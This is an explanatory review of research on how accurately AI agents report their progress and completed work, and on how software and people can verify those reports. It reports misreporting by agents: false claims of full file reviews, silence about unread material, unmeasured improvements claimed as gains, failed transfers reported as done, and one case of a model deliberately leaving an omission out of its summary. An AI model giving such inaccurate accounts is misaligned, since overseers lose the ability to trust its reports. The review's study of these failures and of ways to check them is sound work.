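GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were also right at more than 90% of checkpoints before they changed anything, so they mainly had trouble in the middle of the job. Their accuracy there fell as the work went on, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 21.7% in the first fifth of this stage to 7.3% in the last. In two-thirds of the conversations where these two models had at least two checkpoints in this stage, they got all of them wrong.

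The figures for Sol and Astra depend on a formatting decision. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, and the original scoring program rejected the tags inside it, so Astra scored 0% at every stage. The table shows the results after the researchers removed the wrapper. A real program that expected a bare tag could not have used Astra's mid-task reports, even though they were all correct.

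Five models were least accurate while work was under way. Of their wrong tags at that point, 82% to 90% named an earlier stage and 10% to 18% claimed completion. This tendency to name an earlier stage is weaker than it looks, because two of the three possible wrong tags do so, and a model choosing among them at random would pick one of those two 67% of the time. GPT-4.1 made so many errors that, by these proportions, it falsely claimed completion at roughly 9% to 17% of its mid-task checkpoints.

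Some of the lag may come from the definition of READY. An agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another fits the first half of the definition ("about to act") but not the second ("changed nothing yet"). Conversations in which every mid-task tag was wrong were most common in jobs with several faults. This is consistent with the explanation, but such jobs are probably harder in other ways too.

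Progress reports looked much more accurate in an earlier experiment by Bishop and colleagues (2024), which Wang and colleagues cite. An agent operating on-screen interfaces had to estimate its progress at every step, and human annotators judged 87.4% of the estimates correct. The required estimates and the human judging make the two results hard to compare.

### Caution at the finish

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reported progress well in the middle of a job but often failed to report that it was complete. The timing of these errors is more informative than their direction, since a wrong tag on a finished job can only name an earlier stage.

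The benchmark treats most jobs as complete as soon as the phone is in the required state, even if the customer hasn't yet tried it. At 42 checkpoints, the job was complete but the customer had not confirmed the fix, and Astra did not use the COMPLETED tag at any of them. It also didn't use the tag at 18 checkpoints after it had passed a customer with an unsolved problem to a human colleague. Astra was right at 65 of the remaining 75 checkpoints, or 87%. The split is approximate because the researchers identified confirmations by searching for words such as "works" and "thanks". Still, most of Astra's apparent errors seem to come from a sensible reading of "completed" that differs from the benchmark's.

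### Scripted checkpoints

Real conversations contain few checkpoints at some stages, so Wang and colleagues also built a scripted test called StageIF. It has 12 short jobs, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. The script supplies every turn up to a chosen point, including the agent's own, and the model writes the next one. The model should report its stage at four of the five stopping points, and at the other it should call a tool and report nothing.

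Six of the seven models in the main test reported correctly far less often before the job was finished than afterwards. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-35B gave a correct report for 97.9% of finished jobs but only 2.9% of jobs with one step done. When models failed, they usually left the report out or went straight on to the next tool call, and few of the failures were wrong tags. Adding a reminder reduced omissions but did not stop models from acting when they should have reported. Stating the true stage in the prompt hardly helped.

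Changing the agent's circumstances had a much larger effect. When one of two steps was done, the researchers removed the tool needed for the second and added a note that another system would handle it. The job was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. An agent with nothing left to do may have taken COMPLETED to mean that its own part was over. In a follow-up that varied the two changes separately, each made false reports of completion more common.

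Researchers asked models that had wrongly reported completion to name the stage, and all 820 answers repeated the error. When a model had only left out the tag, it answered the same question correctly 98% of the time. But the correct answer in all of those cases was NEEDS_INFO, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

### What happens when reports control the loop

In a final experiment, eight models carried out the scripted jobs in a working environment under different stopping rules, with 576 runs per rule. A run counted as stalled if the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add.

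| Stopping rule | Job completed | Stopped by a missing tag | Stopped by a false COMPLETED | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tag decides | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call returns control to the user | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The program checks the state and prompts the agent to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The same, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

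Under the tag rule, missing reports ended 14 times as many runs as false reports did. Two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs stopped for a missing tag, so a developer using a different model might hardly notice the problem.

The program's own check did no better than the tags until its prompt also allowed the agent to fill in missing details with defaults. The user's messages under the first two rules already allowed this, so 81.1% is the fairer figure to compare with the results under those rules. The comparison is still rough, because the rules also differed in who prompted the agent to continue and in whether its instructions mentioned tags.

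### Accounts of finished work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports, the ones people are most likely to read, with logs of what the agents had opened. They gave each of 12 models five reviewing jobs, with 20 runs of each job. The jobs were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

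The prompts asked each agent to explain what its review had covered and did not pressure it to cheat. The material for every job fit in each proprietary model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each of the 774 reports from those runs falsely claimed a full review, left the gap unmentioned, or admitted it. It judged 80.4% of the reports misleading, with 52.8% making a false claim and 27.5% not mentioning the gap.

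| Model | Runs with an unread file | False claim, share of those runs | Silence, share of those runs | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
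| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, so a test that counted only false statements would rank it far above the other models. If omitting coverage also counts as a failure, it ties with Claude Fable 5, which nearly always mentioned its coverage but usually overstated it.

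Some of the false claims contain a number, so they have a signed error. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs after opening one, an error of +239. Grok claimed to have read 519 documents after opening 106, and Opus 5 claimed to have read 221 program files after opening 175. Smyth and colleagues picked these runs as clear illustrations and favoured those in which the model had read least, so the errors are larger than usual. A report can also mislead with a correct number. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote correctly that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them.

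The study could not have detected agents underreporting their work. If an agent had opened every file, the program recorded a complete review whatever the agent reported. An agent that read all 240 proofs and reported reading 200 would have passed.

False claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews in which the model had opened every file. Reviews that disclosed a gap missed more, 76.8%, but they told readers that the coverage was incomplete.

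In a further 1,200 runs, six of the models had to either do the work alone or share it with subagents, extra agents that each take part of a job. Sharing the work cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews were incomplete, even though the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

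These rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The judge gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated its work eight times, but this does not show that the verdicts were accurate.

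Inaccurate reports are also common enough in ordinary use to matter. Tang and colleagues (2026, cited by Smyth and colleagues) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes of misalignment. In 22.58% of the episodes they found, an agent misreported its own work.

Developers have begun to measure misreported progress in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

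### Claimed improvements

Sometimes an agent has no way to check what it reports. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. Simulated visitors then used the pages, and a program counted the sign-ups. The agent could not access that program or its records. They compared three rules for deciding which edits to keep, with three runs per rule and six edits per run.

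The agent claimed that all 54 edits would raise sign-ups, but 56% of them did not. A line fitted to these claims, like the one fitted to the fuel reports, would have a slope of zero because the agent made the same claim whatever the edit did.

In one run, the first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added material such as a customer testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent predicted an increase for each edit, so the loop's own record showed six improvements in a row.

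These claims were closer to forecasts than to reports, because the agent made each one before the program had measured the result. An agent told to increase sign-ups will naturally submit edits it expects to work, and it could fairly have written "This should help." A rule that treated the forecasts as results caused the damage.

That rule kept every edit, and its runs ended with an average of 76.7 sign-ups, up from 33.3 at the start. Under another rule, a stronger model accepted or rejected edits after reading the pages and the changes, without seeing the sign-up count. Those runs ended somewhat higher, at 86.7, although 44% of the edits the model accepted lowered sign-ups and it rejected 37.5% of the edits that raised them. Runs under the rule that used the real count reached 113.0.

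Park and Choi also ran a version in which success was visible on the page, which had to meet five requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes in this version. Half of the edits accepted under the rule based on trusting the agent still achieved nothing, but this is weak evidence about the agent's claims, because the rule accepted any edit that came with a reason. The study was a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulation's designers decided which kinds of edit would help.

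### Lagging tags and overstated accounts

Models' mid-task stage tags tended to lag behind their actual progress, while their final reports tended to overstate it. Differences between models cannot explain this, because some of the same models did both. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right tag at only about 16% of mid-task checkpoints, mostly because it named an earlier stage, yet 82.7% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Opus 5 was slow to tag finished repairs as complete but falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews. However, the tests used different settings. For example, Opus 5 ran without reasoning in the tag test and with high reasoning effort in the file reviews.

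Asking for a coded tag rather than an ordinary sentence doesn't seem to explain it either. In one version of StageIF, models had to write "The task is still in progress" or "The task is complete" instead of a tag. They gave the right sentence at 43.7% of checkpoints, compared with 57.4% for the tag. Both forms were nearly always right once the task was finished.

The scoring explains part of the contrast. The file-review study could detect only overstatement, while a wrong tag on a finished job can only be an understatement. Among these measurements, only the tags from unfinished jobs could err in either direction, and those errors tended towards earlier stages.

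The kind of job probably explains much of the rest. During a phone repair, the agent keeps seeing test results and customer replies that indicate work remains. In a file review, it gets no such signal that 60 files are still unopened, and its report describes past work that the reader can't see. The job certainly affects accuracy at the finish, since Opus 5 correctly reported completion at 98.8% of finished checkpoints in StageIF but only 63.6% in the phone repairs.

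No study seems to have collected reports of both progress and completed work from one agent on one job. A researcher could interrupt a review of 240 files after the agent has opened 60, ask how many it has read, and ask again at the end. If the agent answered 40 the first time and 240 the second, the timing of the report would matter more than the task.

### Why agents overclaim

An agent that falsely claims a full review may have lost track of its work. Models count long lists badly, and one that has opened 175 of 221 files could easily miss the gap. But losing track cannot explain why an agent would claim to have reviewed 240 files after opening one. It should also produce more false claims when the review is nearly complete, but Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of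 it. Losing track is a more plausible explanation when subagents do the reading, because the main agent may know only what they tell it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

A model could make the same claims out of habits of report writing, without having counted anything. The reports in its training text were presumably written mostly by people who had done the work, so "I read all 240 files" is a natural thing to write under a heading about scope. Smyth and colleagues saw a related habit when they gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. When the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its usual, correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. This resembles the substitution of the real date of the Battle of White Mountain for the date in the prompt.

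Training may also reward overclaiming. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim can score as high as finished work, and an admission of failure may score lower. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its o3 model, then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The explanation could still be right, because those reviews were tedious but possible, and the training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

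Rewards could have the same effect even if graders never accepted a false claim. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, training would never have taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Testing either explanation would require training similar models, some with graders that check the logs and some with graders that do not, but none of these three studies trained a model.

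The last possibility is concealment, in which the agent notices the gap in its reasoning and deliberately leaves it out of the report. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) includes such a case, in which GPT-6 Astra left material out of a data export and decided not to mention the omission in its summary, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The file-review study cannot show how often this happens, because it defined overclaiming without regard to intent and its judge did not see the agents' reasoning. Asking an agent to list its unread files would narrow the possibilities. If it can list them, it has not lost track of them, though it may still have claimed a full review out of habit.

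## When a status report can be relied on

A reader can judge each number in a status report by how it got there. Software may have inserted it from a record, or the model may have copied, counted or estimated it. Knowing this helps the reader decide how far to trust the number and which record to check it against.

### Reading a report line by line

Suppose an agent started checking 1,150 customer records for missing postcodes at 13:00, and later sent its manager these six lines:

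| Line of the report | Likely origin | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Report time: 14:20 | Software inserted it | The timestamp on the message |
| Records to check: 1,150 | The model copied it from the request | A count of the records in the database |
| Records checked: 412 | The model counted | The mark the agent leaves on each checked record |
| Missing postcodes: about 60 | The model took it from a summary of its earlier work | A search for empty postcodes among the checked records |
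| Time remaining: 50 minutes | The model estimated it | None until the job ends |
| All corrections saved and tested | The model described its own work | The database's change history and the test log |

The manager can't tell from the text alone where each line came from, because a model can write "Report time: 14:20" without access to a clock. The developer knows which lines the software fills in and could label them.

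The agent probably copied the total correctly, but the figure is out of date if colleagues have added 30 records since the morning. The count of 412 is less reliable, especially if the agent's context has been compacted. No one can confirm the estimate of the time remaining yet, but the manager can compare it with the agent's pace. The agent checked 412 records in 80 minutes, so the other 738 should take about 143 minutes, nearly three times as long as it estimated.

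The last line deserves the most suspicion, even though it contains no number. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the work and only 3.2% misreported a quantity. Wrong numbers may be more common than this, since few users check them. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

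In one of the numerical cases, an agent reported that pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14. It had added four files, so the true total was 10. Counting the new files twice would give 14. When the user asked how the list had grown so suddenly, the agent listed the folder and found the mistake. It then had to correct a project file that contained the same wrong total.

A record confirms a claim only if it concerns the same object and the same version. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A third reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the older version. Likewise, a test log from before the agent's last correction would not confirm the last line of the manager's report.

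Fixing one of these problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes.

### An alarm at 25% fuel

Errors of similar size can have very different consequences. Suppose the ship's low-fuel alarm responds to the narrator's figure instead of the gauge, and sounds when that figure falls to 25%. Narrator C, who reports 5 plus half the true value, sets it off when

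5 + 0.5 × true = 25, so true = 40

Narrator D, who reports 25 plus half the true value, sets it off when

25 + 0.5 × true = 25, so true = 0

With C, the player refuels earlier than necessary and loses a little time, whereas with D the alarm doesn't sound until the tank is empty. D was more accurate in the earlier comparison, but it would strand the ship. A developer choosing a narrator for this job should therefore check the direction of its errors near 25%, where C reports 17.5% and D reports 37.5%.

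### Correcting a known bias

If the developer knows a narrator's line, they can reverse it:

true = (reported − a) / b

For D, a report of 37.5% gives (37.5 − 25)/0.5, or 25%. The developer could therefore keep D and set the alarm to sound at 37.5%. For C, the right setting would be 17.5%.

This correction works only if the reports stay close to the line. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any random error, so if D's reports vary by 3 points either way, the corrected figures vary by 6. If the slope is 0, the report doesn't depend on the fuel level, and no formula can recover the true level from it.

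A correction also fails if the bias changes. If the developer sets the alarm to 17.5% for C and then replaces C with D, the alarm will never sound, because D reports 25% even for an empty tank. Real models differ enough for this to matter. Dividing GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts by three would improve them, but the same correction would typically reduce GPT-6 Astra's to less than half the true time.

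The accuracy of a status report can depend as much on the stage of the job as on the model. The narrator in the lantern game understated how much light was left mainly when the lantern was nearly full, and was accurate near the end. A correction fitted to the early turns would therefore overstate the remaining light in the last turns.

The direction of error can also differ between agents and between kinds of work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 proposed code changes by five agents and classified 432 descriptions that at least partly mismatched the code. GitHub Copilot's mismatched descriptions mostly claimed changes it had not made (74.0%), while Cursor's mostly left out changes it had made (52.8%). Mismatched descriptions of bug fixes tended to claim changes that had not been made, and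 those of reorganised code tended to leave changes out. A reviewer who assumed that every agent had done less than it described would be wrong about many of Cursor's mismatches.

The developer therefore has to measure the bias again whenever the model, task or prompt changes, and check it at every stage. That requires the true fuel readings, and a developer who has those can usually connect the alarm directly to the gauge.

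### Keeping the number outside the model

In *Orchestrated Reality*'s game design, the model writes a passage of story on each turn and, separately, proposes a change such as "set gold to 42". Software checks that the change has the right format, that the character has permission to make it and that it obeys the game's rules, then stores the new value. The status display shows the stored health, gold and inventory, so a mistake in the story can't change the totals. The software also puts the relevant stored values into the model's next prompt.

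A careless proposal can still make the status report wrong. In the earlier example, the narrator described buying a potion but forgot to deduct the 20 gold. If the narrator made the same mistake under this design, it would propose no change to the gold, and the software would have nothing to reject unless a rule linked the potion to its price. The paper acknowledges that its rules are incomplete and that nothing checks the prose, so the display could show 42 gold while the story describes an empty purse. In one 24-turn session, the story kept changing which of a character's hands was missing a finger.

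The researchers report no effect size because they ran few trials and their model judge's scores varied too much. Under their design, replaying a game exactly would require recording every model call. They also plan to give each character its own model, which would multiply the cost.

A simpler method suits reports that only restate data. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), models wrote the name of a data field wherever a value belonged, and software inserted the value. In the ship's case, the model would write the name of the fuel field and the player would see 37%. In a check of basketball summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right field more than 99% of the time. The surrounding words can still mislead, since the model could write "barely 37% left."

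*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a system in which the model writes the number but the display software controls a "verified" mark. The model attaches a reference to a source figure, and the software shows the mark only if the two match under a stated rule. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, a growth rate written as "6%" gets the mark when the source figure is 5.7%. The model can't produce the mark by writing "verified" in its text. But a correct number without a reference stays unmarked, and Solatorio warns that readers may think the mark also covers the reasoning around the number.

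### Figures that show their derivation

Some figures are not in any record, so the model has to derive them. In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) built a system that summarises projections of COVID-19 under different vaccination policies. Before each bullet point, the model must list the rows it used, the values in them and any calculation, then confirm that every number in the bullet appears in this working. In one case, it subtracts 130,196 from 208,683 to get 78,487 hospitalisations avoided. Software removes the working from the published summary and saves it as a log, so an editor can retrace the calculation.

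A language model checked three summaries containing 90 figures in total and judged 100%, 89% and 100% of the figures correct. Accuracy fell from 100% to 70% when the researchers removed the working. But the working was also one of the sources the checker could consult, so removing it may have made correct figures harder to confirm as well as making errors more common.

EpiNarrate's advantage over a strong model is also unclear. GPT-5.5 scored 100%, 88% and 100% when the researchers gave it a sample of the data and asked for a summary. However, its summaries contained only 56 figures and covered fewer of the experts' main findings. EpiNarrate used Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, and took three to five minutes per set of projections.

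A figure can be misleading even when its derivation is easy to follow. According to one generated summary, wider vaccination reduced deaths "by 6.6% to 8.4%". The source values were −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, so both ends of the range were real, but it left out a 0.4% increase in deaths.

### Programs that act on reports

Programs that coordinate agents typically check that an agent has reached a declared end state, but not that its output is correct, according to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026). Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, measured how often such a check would give the wrong result. They asked seven models to copy a file to another site in a live storage network, eight times each. The file arrived within the 30-second deadline in 33 runs and missed it in 23. A program that relied on the agents' reports would have accepted 21 of the 23 failures.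 It would also have missed nine successes, because the agents never reported them.

In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had looked at the system first. Five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been accepted, and four times it mistook the size of a whole folder for the size of the file. Six times it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In a few other cases, the file arrived, but after a deadline the prompt had not mentioned. A log entry showing that an agent checked its work is therefore weak evidence that its report is true, unless the reader also looks at what the agent found.

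Clearer instructions improved the agents' work more than their reports. In a separate comparison, the researchers told the agents exactly what counted as completion, including the deadline. Failures fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

Orzechowski and colleagues then gave the decision to a separate program, which measured the file's size at the destination every three seconds. If the file missed the deadline, the program waited longer or sent the agent back to try again. Of 112 runs, half with an artificial delay, it accepted 109 as complete and labelled three unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109.

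The check added 5% to 17% to the cost of model use for the two models with billing data. It tests only the condition someone specified beforehand, in this case the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass.

### How people read reports

People who check an agent's work also miss errors, often while feeling confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available tests. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

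A visible fault seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These groups are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A good record also makes people check less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 31.8% reported paying less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. This is sensible if the next task is similar, but copying 20 figures correctly is no evidence that an agent's forecasts are accurate. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes other shortcuts, such as taking a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

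Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent that used a web browser. In one session, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The cart contained two, but the participant believed the log. In six other sessions, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The final answer was a saving in dollars, which looked the same whether the agent had found the ticket price or guessed it.

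The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. In a study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 60 people checked basketball summaries. Linking each number to its source cut checking time by 20%, but people found no more errors. Showing a number's source therefore saves work, but it doesn't replace a comparison by software.

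### When an imperfect report is good enough

Many numbers don't need checking, and checking every one would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. In the credit card and lantern tests, recent Claude models rarely got a supplied figure wrong when they wrote it in digits. If a shop's software puts the current stock count in the prompt, a customer can reasonably believe a chatbot that reports 12 left. Yang and colleagues judged 62.8% of the work reports they sampled to be free of false or unsupported claims.

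Software can also narrow what a person has to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. The detector can't tell whether a claim is true if the log contains no evidence about it.

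Readers can use even a report with errors to decide what to check. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants used a summary this way, opening the details only when something seemed wrong. The manager of the customer records could do the same. The estimate of 50 minutes is probably wrong, but it conflicts with the agent's pace, which is a good reason to search for the marks on the checked records. If the search returns 412, the agent is probably just too optimistic about the time. If it returns 800, the estimate is plausible and the agent's count is wrong.
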